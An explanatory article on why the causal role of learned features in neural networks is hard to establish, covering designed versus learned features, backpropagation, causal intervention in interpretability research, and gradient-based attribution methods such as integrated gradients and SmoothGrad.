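# Why the causal link between learned features and a neural network's output is hard to establish

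## What is learned feature extraction?

In learned feature extraction, a machine-learning model learns from data which properties of its input to use. Broadly, a feature is any measurable property that helps tell one case from another, such as the brightness of a pixel, a vertical edge, or the number of times a word occurs in an email. For decades, engineers chose these properties and wrote code to measure them. Deep neural networks, which are behind most current image recognition and all large language models, learn them during training. This change made models much more accurate. But nobody has a list of the properties a trained network uses, so when a network driving a car brakes for a pedestrian, or fails to, nobody can look up which property of the camera image produced the output.

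### A detector with designed features

The pedestrian detector that Dalal and Triggs described in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) shows the older way of working. Its input is a small window cut from a photograph, and the task is to say whether the window contains a person. The program measures how sharply, and in which direction, brightness changes at each point. It divides the window into a grid of patches and adds up, for each patch, how much edge runs in each of several directions. After a correction for local contrast, the totals from all the patches form one long list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, which the field calls HOG after the paper's title. A linear classifier then turns the list into a score:

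score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much a measurement raises or lowers the score, and b is a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the detector reports a person.

An algorithm set the weights from labelled photographs, but *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that training in systems of this kind adjusted only the classifier and never the features. Dalal and Triggs chose the features themselves, by testing how each stage of the computation affected performance, so every x had a meaning before training began, such as "strength of near-vertical edges in the patch at the upper left". The score is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ plus a constant. An engineer who wanted to know why the detector had mistaken a lamp post for a person could sort those products, find the largest, and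 trace each one to a definite property of the picture.

### One forward pass through a network

A convolutional network, the standard type for images from 2012 onwards, starts from the raw pixels and consists of layers of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. In 2015, the common choice of nonlinear function was the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, no more powerful than the linear classifier above.

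Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. Units at different positions share the same weights, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it occurs in the image. Pooling layers merge neighbouring activations, typically by keeping the largest. The final layer produces one score for each possible label. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a network's highest scores for a photograph of a Samoyed, a white and rather wolf-like dog, included 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf.

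The computation that turns pixels into scores is called the forward pass. In AlexNet, the network that transformed the field in 2012, it runs through eight layers with about 60 million weights and takes roughly a billion multiplications per image. The computation is deterministic, and anyone who has the file of weights can repeat it and print every activation.

### How training shapes the hidden units

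The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A labelled photograph specifies the correct output but not what any hidden unit should do. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) contrasts its networks with earlier ones whose "feature analysers" had connections fixed by hand. In the paper's networks, the desired states of the hidden units "are not specified by the task", so the learning procedure must determine what those units represent.

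A network learns its features by gradient descent. The weights start as small random numbers. The network processes an example, and a formula measures the error. Rumelhart and colleagues used the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs; image classifiers and language models now normally use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly. (In HOG, "gradient" instead means a change of brightness across a picture.) Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats over many examples. Language models train the same way, with the next word of a text in place of a human label.

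Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. Take one hidden unit with activation h, connected to one output unit by a weight w, where both units use the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. With the squared difference as the measure of error, the error signals for the two units are:

δ(output) = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

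δ(hidden) = h × (1 − h) × w × δ(output)

Each weight changes by the learning rate, a small constant, multiplied by the error signal of the unit the weight leads into and by the activation of the unit it comes from.

Suppose that early in training h and the output are both 0.5, the target is 0.1 and w is −0.3. The output's error signal is −0.4 × 0.25 = −0.1, so the output should fall. The hidden unit's signal is 0.25 × (−0.3) × (−0.1) = +0.0075, so its activation should rise, because this unit pushes the output down. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from each input with a value of 1 grows by 0.00375. If w had started at +0.3, the same example would have reduced those weights by the same amount. What the unit comes to respond to depends on the examples, the other weights and a random starting point, and nobody chooses or names that property during training.

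### A network small enough to read

In the book chapter *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams worked through an example with a single hidden unit. The network has to compute exclusive-or, which means it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, so the network needs an intermediate quantity.

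A person can design a feature by hand. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of +1 from each of two inputs and a threshold of 1.5, so that it turns on only when both inputs are on. The inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of +1, the output has a threshold of 0.5, and the hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −2. The hidden unit means "both on" because its designer chose that meaning, and it keeps the output off when both inputs are on.

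Rumelhart and colleagues then trained a network with the same wiring, starting from random weights. After 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, it had weights of −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output unit, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output unit, with positive biases on both units. The calculation below uses biases of 2.2 for the hidden unit and 6.3 for the output unit. For the input (1, 0), the hidden sum is 2.2 − 6.4 = −4.2, which the logistic function turns into an activation of about 0.015. The output sum is 6.3 − 4.2 − 9.4 × 0.015, or about 1.96, so the output is 0.88.

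| Inputs | Desired output | Hidden unit, designed | Hidden unit, learned | Output, learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The two networks give the same output for every possible input when rounded to 0 or 1, but their hidden units differ. The learned unit is on when *neither* input is on. So knowing a network's output for every input can still leave open which intermediate property it computes. The weights settle the question here, but only because someone can run all four cases and look for a phrase that fits the pattern. "Neither on" is a reader's description of five weights and two biases, and it appears nowhere in the network or in the training data. Nobody can check AlexNet this way, because it has some 60 million weights and there are too many possible photographs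 to run.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network on the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input didn't indicate anyone's nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the remaining four right. Six hidden units encoded the people, but the researchers could plainly interpret only three from their weights: one separated English from Italian, one tracked generation, and one tracked the branch of the family. The researchers had shrunk every weight slightly after each update to make the result easier to interpret, and they knew what to look for because they knew the family trees in advance.

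### Input features, learned features and concepts

Writers on neural networks use "feature" to mean several things, and mixing them up causes much confusion about explanations. An *input feature* is one entry of the data given to the model, such as a pixel, a word piece or a column of a table. A *learned feature* is a property of the input that a network learns to compute in its hidden layers. A *concept* is a property that people can name, such as "wheel" or "negative sentiment", whether or not the network computes it. In the family-tree network, the unit that stands for Colin is an input feature, the quantity that the generation unit computes is a learned feature, and "generation" is a concept that matches that quantity well. The distinction hardly mattered in the 2005 detector because the classifier's inputs already had names.

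In larger networks, learned features match concepts inconsistently. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, examined single units in a network of AlexNet's design. They computed each unit's activation on about 10 million held-out image regions and displayed the regions with the highest values. Some units responded to people or text, others to arrays of dots or reflections on shiny surfaces. This simple method gives fairly persuasive evidence of what activates a unit most strongly, but it doesn't show what a moderate activation means or whether the network's final score depends on the unit at all. A property may also be spread over many units, and one unit may respond to several unrelated properties. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

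Learned features are harder to interpret in deeper layers. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so people can view them as images, which mostly show edges and patches of contrasting colour. In higher layers, as Zeiler and Fergus explained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), the weights can't be projected directly onto pixels, so researchers need indirect methods. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still says that looking inside the layers doesn't produce pictures that are easy to interpret.

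### Why learned features replaced designed ones

Learned features far outperformed hand-engineered ones at the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The best system with hand-engineered features left the right label out of its top five guesses 26.2% of the time. AlexNet's entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, cut that to 15.3%. Dive into Deep Learning puts a single network at about 18%, which is still a large drop. The chapter attributes the timing of this advance to a labelled dataset of over a million images, graphics processors fast enough to train on it, and better training techniques.

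Object detection followed within about a year. On a standard test, a detector by Girshick and colleagues scored 53.7% in mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A highly tuned detector built on HOG scored 33.4%. Because those two systems differed in more than their features, a fairer comparison is with a system that took its candidate regions from the same algorithm as the new detector but described them with hand-designed features. That system scored 35.1%. Part of the new detector's lead came from an extra step that corrected the position of its boxes, but it still scored 50.2% without that step.

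The underlying difficulty is that a good feature has to ignore large differences and preserve small ones. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, LeCun and colleagues observe, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. Designed features handled this crudely and lost information on the way. The researchers behind *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) asked people to find objects in pictures reconstructed from HOG alone, and people did worse than they did with the original photographs. On cars they only tied with the HOG-based detector, which suggests that it had already got most of what HOG could offer. (People have no practice with such pictures, so some of the gap may be due to the viewers.)

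The last stage of the 2013 detector was a set of linear classifiers, one for each kind of object, of the same type that Dalal and Triggs had used. An engineer could still multiply the weights by the features and sort the products. But the features were now 4,096 activations from a trained network, and the top entry in the sorted list would be a unit number with no description.

### Explanation after training

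Pedestrian detection has since moved to neural networks, where the loss of transparency is a practical problem. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022), a survey of automated driving, describes models that perform better but are less transparent. People cannot easily verify these models, although both developers and users want to understand their decisions.

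The usual response is a post-hoc explanation, which uses a method outside the model to explain its output after training. Research of this kind on convolutional networks is recent, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) dates the first attempts to visualise them to 2013. The most widely used form is attribution, which scores each feature for its part in a particular output. These are usually input features, so for an image the result is a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered.

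For the 2005 detector, the products wᵢxᵢ already serve as such scores. A network has no equally obvious scores, as the exclusive-or example shows. Switching the first input on raises the output from 0.10 to 0.88 when the second input is off, but lowers it from 0.88 to 0.11 when the second is on. The weights and the change to the first input are the same in both cases, so any single number for that input's part in the output depends on which outputs we choose to compare.

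## What would it mean for a feature to cause an output?

Safety engineers have asked that the features a model uses be causes of the outcome. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, borrowed the idea from older branches of engineering, where one way to deal with a hazard is to leave it out of the design, as when builders fill an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. For a trained model, Varshney proposed excluding every feature that is not causally related to the outcome. Training data have unknown quirks that may vanish once the model is in use, and complex models learn these quirks because doing so raises their accuracy. Dropping such features may lower accuracy on data that resemble the training data, but Varshney accepted that loss in exchange for less uncertainty about what the model will do when the data change.

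Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, turned the proposal into a rule. They went through the software part of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, and wrote new requirements where the old ones did not fit machine learning. One of these, MLFS1, requires an analysis showing that "all features used by the ML model are causally related to the output". Their example of an unacceptable feature is the average pixel value of an image, roughly its overall brightness. A pedestrian detector should not use it, even if it correlates strongly with pedestrians in a particular dataset.

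### Causes of the prediction and causes in the world

The brightness example does not fit the wording of MLFS1. Suppose that a detector computes a photograph's average brightness and adds a positive multiple of it to its score. Brightening the photograph then raises the score, so brightness is a cause of the detector's output. The same holds for any feature that a model really uses, because using a feature just means that the output depends on it. Read literally, MLFS1 therefore excludes almost nothing. Brightness is unsuitable because its link to people on the road is an accident of how the data was collected. Salay and Czarnecki use "output", "classification" and "prediction" in their explanation without settling whether they mean the model's answer or the fact in the world that the answer describes.

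We can ask separately whether changing a feature would change what the model computes, and whether the feature has a stable causal connection with whatever the label records, such as the presence of a person. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate these questions by giving each feature two variables, the true property of the object and the number that goes into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change the number without changing the object, and so can study the algorithm without knowing how the properties affect one another in the world. Conversely, *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that the causal structure of a model has, a priori, nothing to do with the causal structure of the world, so a complete account of why a detector produced its score would still not show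 that it had used a sensible feature.

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) gives the example of a hospital that trains a network to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays, taking its negative and positive examples from two different collections. The collections also differ in how much space the images show above the patient's shoulders, and the network learns to use that space. The space affects the network's output, although it has no bearing on whether the patient is infected.

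Even in the world outside the model, "causally related" could mean two things, because a feature may be a cause of the label or an effect of it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) points out that learning problems need not predict effects from causes. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 moves the hand, which produces the image, so the class is the cause and the pixels are the effect. Likewise, in pedestrian detection, the person in the road causes the edges in the picture. If Varshney's proposal meant keeping only the causes of the label, a pedestrian detector would have no features left.

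*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) argues that a model built on the causes of the label stays valid under any intervention on the features, provided that the data include all those causes. The guarantee is weaker if the model also uses effects of the label. A model that relies on symptoms, for example, can fail when something interferes with them, as when a drug suppresses a fever without curing the infection. Image recognition has to rely on effects, such as the edges a pedestrian produces in a camera image, so it has only the weaker guarantee. A life-size poster of a person can produce those edges when no pedestrian is there.

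"Output" can also mean either a score or a decision. Vandenburgh describes a model that must report whether x is 1, where x and y are both 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z exceeds 0.5. When x is 1, changing y from 0 to 1 raises z from 1 to 1.3. When x is 0, z is 0 for either value of y. So y affects the score but never the answer, which is correct for either value of y. An explanation of the score would still reasonably mention y.

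### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Most of the vocabulary for such questions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts them into three levels. Questions of association are about what goes together in observed data. Questions of intervention are about what happens when somebody changes something. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting the variable X to the value x while leaving the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself establish a claim at a higher one.

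An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how far association and intervention can diverge. Take a model that simply returns its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and data in which the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average output over all the data is ½. Among the cases where x₂ happens to be 1, x₁ is 1 as well, so the average output is 1. But if an experimenter sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as before, the average stays at ½:

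E[f | x₂ = 1] = 1

E[f | do(x₂ = 1)] = ½

Here E stands for the average, and the bar means "given". The second input predicts the output perfectly and has no effect on it.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who study the insides of language models should state their claims in these terms. Their example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

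| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict y across a set of prompts? | Someone can read off refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does do(h = h′) change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new kinds of attack |
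| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the safeguards, which change to h would have produced a refusal? | That change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

The authors also tried to measure how often published claims go beyond their evidence. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as belonging to a higher level than the method behind them. They assigned levels partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely, so they call these potential mismatches rather than errors.

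A forward pass is deterministic and, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) observes, remains so under any fixed intervention. An analyst can therefore rerun the same prompt with altered activations and see what the network would have computed, whereas a doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug from the same patient at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations but is justified for claims about concepts. For example, nobody can test the claim "The model would have refused if it had represented the request as dangerous" without knowing which change to the activations would amount to representing danger.

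### Choosing what to change

The causal link between a feature and a network's output is still unclear, partly because an experimenter must first decide what counts as a feature. This is so even though networks ought to be ideal subjects for causal research. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) remarks that researchers have complete control over a network's computation, whereas counterfactual evidence is hard to get in a clinical trial.

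Researchers have to choose which parts of a network to treat as meaningful, because a network does not come divided into such parts. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists several candidates, including single neurons, directions in the space of activations, circuits made of many components, and attention heads, which move information between words in a language model. It warns that a wrong assumption about the basic parts will make the analysis fail. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that separated function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling that unit's contribution had a negligible effect, changing the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a measure of information). Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output, and so from every unit that carried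 the distinction, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. An experimenter who tested only the single unit would have concluded that the model did not use the distinction.

Searching for the unit with the largest effect carries the opposite risk, because what a unit can make the network do may differ from what the network does on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that intervening on a direction that an algorithm learned for this purpose can change the output even at a place in the network where copying in the entire state from another input does not.

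### Leaving the range of natural inputs

The intervention on f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ gave the right answer even though it created combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, because the same simple formula applies to every input. But training does not directly constrain a network's output on inputs unlike its training data, so that output may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary inputs.

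Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a small geometric argument in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to prove that the same problem arises inside the network. Suppose that the natural activations of two units, for inputs of one class, fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one natural point lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). An experimenter who combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gets (r, r). Although both coordinates came from natural activations, this point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. The researchers extend the proof to almost any shape, except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

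Whether this matters depends on the later layers and on the claim. If the difference has no effect on those layers, a claim about the network's overall behaviour is unaffected. But the unnatural point may change the output just as the experimenter predicted by activating a pathway that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Some published experiments depart far from natural conditions. Grant and colleagues cite work that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

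### Named properties that change together

A safety argument needs features that people can name, such as the shape of a wing or the presence of fluid in a lung. Each of these features depends on many pixels, and changing one feature usually changes others. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of symmetry in photographs of skin lesions, which dermatologists use in diagnosis. Making a symmetric lesion asymmetric requires repainting much of the image, which also alters the lesion's area, average colour and border length. There are endless ways to repaint the image, and they may lead to different conclusions.

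Even a rough edit can be informative. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) describe a test of Google's image-labelling service in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. The service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". Google revised the system but denied there was evidence of systematic bias related to skin tone.

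Where no such edit is possible, researchers have to work from unaltered images and face confounding, in which two properties can occur together because a third causes both. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) warns that a predictor can be highly accurate on observed images and completely wrong about what would happen if somebody manipulated them. Sani and colleagues point out that this problem disappears when explaining the network's own prediction, because the pixels alone determine it. The image as a whole is therefore not confounded with the prediction, but the problem returns when an explanation replaces the pixels with a short list of named properties.

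As a remedy, the researchers apply an existing causal discovery algorithm called FCI to a table that lists the named properties of each image alongside the network's prediction. FCI tests which variables remain associated once others are held constant. It then draws a graph in which a one-way arrow marks a cause, a two-headed arrow marks an unmeasured common cause, and a third symbol marks relationships that cannot be determined from the data. The researchers specify in advance only that a prediction cannot cause the contents of an image.

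The first test used artificial images of bars, circles and rectangles. The label depended only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles correlated with the label without affecting it. A network trained on 5,000 images reached 81% accuracy. The researchers then left circles out of the table, to imitate an expert who overlooks something important. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction. It joined rectangles to the prediction with a two-headed arrow, a sign that something was missing from the table.

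The results on real images are harder to judge because, as Sani and colleagues acknowledge, there is no known truth to check the graphs against. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy, the method most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape, out of 26 attributes, as possible causes. For a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays, it identified three findings, including effusion (fluid around the lung). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant. But their comparison group consisted of X-rays with no reported findings, so any X-ray with a finding had to come from the pneumonia group.

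Reimers and colleagues test one property at a time. They reason that the typical properties of a class are correlated through the true label, so they hold the label fixed and test whether the property still varies with the network's output among images of the same class. If it does, they count the property as relevant. To check the method, they trained a tiny network to tell a box from a cross. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross, and the network could detect only one of them. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the network's output, each accounting for at least 97.8% of the variation. Once the researchers held the label fixed, only the pattern that the network used remained significant.

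In a classifier of skin lesions, the test found that symmetry mattered for identifying seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, but found no sign that it mattered for melanoma. In another experiment, the test found no sign that a bird classifier used the yellow and white head markings that distinguish two species of sparrow. That experiment had only 120 images, so its failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

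Holding the label fixed removes only the confounding that runs through the label. In Sani and colleagues' artificial images, circles make rectangles more likely even within each class. With enough images, the test would flag rectangles as relevant to a network that responded to circles and ignored rectangles. FCI handled that case correctly, but it needs several annotated properties at once, and it assumes that two variables have no causal link between them if they are independent in the data. Both methods can test only properties that someone has already named.

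### When features interact

Even when features are well defined and the changes made to them are realistic, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, as in the exclusive-or network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) calls this a central difficulty for networks with millions of parameters.

If one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first does not always cause the third. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, an input feature may change a hidden feature, and the hidden feature may change the output, while the input feature makes no difference to the output. Testing each link separately is therefore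 not enough to show that the input feature affects the output.

Redundancy creates a different problem. Most experiments on networks assume an account of causation that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. In Mueller's counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so by this test neither rock made a difference.

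A function of two features has the same structure:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Suppose x₁ is 1 when a picture shows legs, x₂ is 1 when it shows a head and shoulders, and an output of 1 means "pedestrian". The input to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0), the reference input that represents the absence of both features.

| x₁ (legs) | x₂ (head and shoulders) | f(x₁, x₂) | Change from (1, 1) |
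|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | legs removed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | head and shoulders removed |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | both removed |

Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two features is present and 0 if both are absent. Each feature is sufficient for an output of 1, but neither is necessary. An experimenter who starts with both present and removes each one separately would see no change and conclude that neither matters. Starting with both absent would give the opposite impression, because adding either feature takes the output from 0 to 1. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a feature where it is present and inserting it where it is absent. Testing every combination of features would be safer still, but 20 features have more than a million combinations.

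Exact redundancy of this kind may be rare. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had shown it in a large language model, where several causes of the same effect usually add together, so each makes a measurable contribution. However, researchers had found backup components that take over when an experimenter disables the main ones. The function-word unit also shows that a single component's measured contribution can be close to zero even when the model relies heavily on the feature it carries.

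For f at (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so scores that describe these removals must both be 0. Those scores can't also add up to the full difference between the input and the baseline, as scores of ½ and ½ do.

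## What do gradient-based attribution methods compute?

Gradient-based attribution methods start from tiny changes to the input, because their effects take little computation to find. Removing a whole feature, such as the legs in a picture of a pedestrian, is a much larger change. Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, can continue back to the input to calculate how an output varies with each pixel.

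### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these rates of change into a picture. They began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear model approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

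Here S is the score for one class, and w lists its derivative with respect to every pixel. To make the map, a program runs the image through the network, does one backward pass from the score to the pixels, and takes the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value.

Each derivative supports an exact causal statement about the network. Changing one pixel by a tiny amount ε, with the others fixed, changes the score by ε times the derivative, with an error that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. Simonyan and colleagues also expected pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest. Their boxes missed the object in 46.4% of cases, against 29.9% for the winner, which had training data on object locations. Their network had learned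 only from image labels, so the derivatives carry information about where an object is. Because a map might highlight only an object's most distinctive part, they had to extend the highlighted areas to pixels of similar colour to cover whole objects.

For the pedestrian example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for legs and x₂ for head and shoulders, the derivatives are:

∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 − x₁

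At (1, 1) both derivatives are 0. These zeros are correct for tiny changes, since lowering both features to 0.99 reduces the output only to 0.9999. But they don't show that the output would fall to 0 if both features were removed. The output has saturated, or levelled off, so small changes to the features barely affect it.

Saturation can also occur with a single feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Raising x from 0 to 1 takes this output from 0 to 0.993, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. This reproduces the products wᵢxᵢ for a linear model, but it still gives only 0.034 here and 0 for both features of f.

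### Integrated gradients

If the slope is flat at the input, it must have been steeper somewhere on the way there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The integrated gradient for feature i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, these points are darker versions of the photograph. A program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points, averages it for each feature, and multiplies each average by that feature's total change from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient computations to come within 5% of the integral, but for a translation system they needed 100 to 1,000.

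For f with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α), where both derivatives equal 1 − α:

IG₁ = IG₂ = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½

The two scores add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. This property, called completeness, holds for any network that is smooth enough, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change between its ends. Users can also check the total to see whether they need more steps. With only 20 steps, the published approximation gives 0.475 for each feature, so the total is 0.05 too low.

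The sum of the scores is the exact effect of replacing the entire baseline with the entire input. Each feature's score is the average gradient for that feature along the line from baseline to input, multiplied by how much the feature changes. This score can differ from the effect of adding or removing the feature. In f, the legs have a score of ½, but adding them has an effect of 1 and removing them has an effect of 0.

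The scores also don't show how the features combine. The product x₁x₂ outputs 1 only when both features are present, and integrated gradients give it the same ½ and ½ at (1, 1). A detector that responds to either feature and one that needs both therefore get the same scores, although covering the legs would switch off only the second. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

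The scores can still expose mistakes. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, the researchers noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose that the reference picture shows a person whose legs are behind a parked car, so that the baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0). The line to (1, 1) now consists of the points (α, 1). The derivative for legs is 1 − 1 = 0 all the way, and the head and shoulders don't change:

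IG₁ = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 0 dα = 0

IG₂ = (1 − 1) × ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 0

The function and input are unchanged, but both scores have dropped from ½ to 0 because the output is already 1 at the new baseline, which leaves no difference to divide between the features. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. A new baseline can also move credit from one feature to another. Sarpong and Commey show that for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1.

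For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects and normally gets a score near zero. They compare this with how people assign blame in everyday life, by judging a cause against its absence. But a pixel that is black in the photograph equals its baseline value, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 and the pixel scores 0 however the network uses it. If a network correctly recognised a black ball on a white background, the attribution map would not show the ball. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out this problem in *SmoothGrad* for any method that multiplies by pixel values.

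The effect can be large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a black baseline to an average-image baseline reversed the sign of the attributions for most features of the same image. They advise against black baselines for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They also argue that attributions should depend on the baseline, provided that researchers state which one they used and don't present the result as the only one. That seems right mathematically, but someone applying the method to a pedestrian detector still has to decide whether "no pedestrian" means a black frame, a blurred street or the same street a second earlier, because nothing in the network determines which is correct.

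Expected gradients avoids picking a single baseline image by averaging over many baselines from the training data. If the four combinations of legs and head-and-shoulders were equally common in the data, only the baseline (0, 0) would contribute, and each feature of f would score ⅛. The scores depend on the dataset, and an exact calculation needs a full set of steps for every baseline.

The straight line is also a choice. A path that adds the legs first and the head and shoulders second gives the legs a score of 1 and the head and shoulders a score of 0, because the legs alone take the output to 1. The opposite order reverses the scores. All such paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. This is a fairness argument that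 draws on economists' rules for sharing costs. It doesn't show that the network processes its input along that line.

### SmoothGrad and unstable slopes

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations, that the network really relies on scattered pixels or that its derivatives fluctuate over tiny changes in the input in a way that means little. To illustrate the second, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to people. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel changed sharply. This is a single example, and they present the link between unstable derivatives and speckled maps as a conjecture.

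Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

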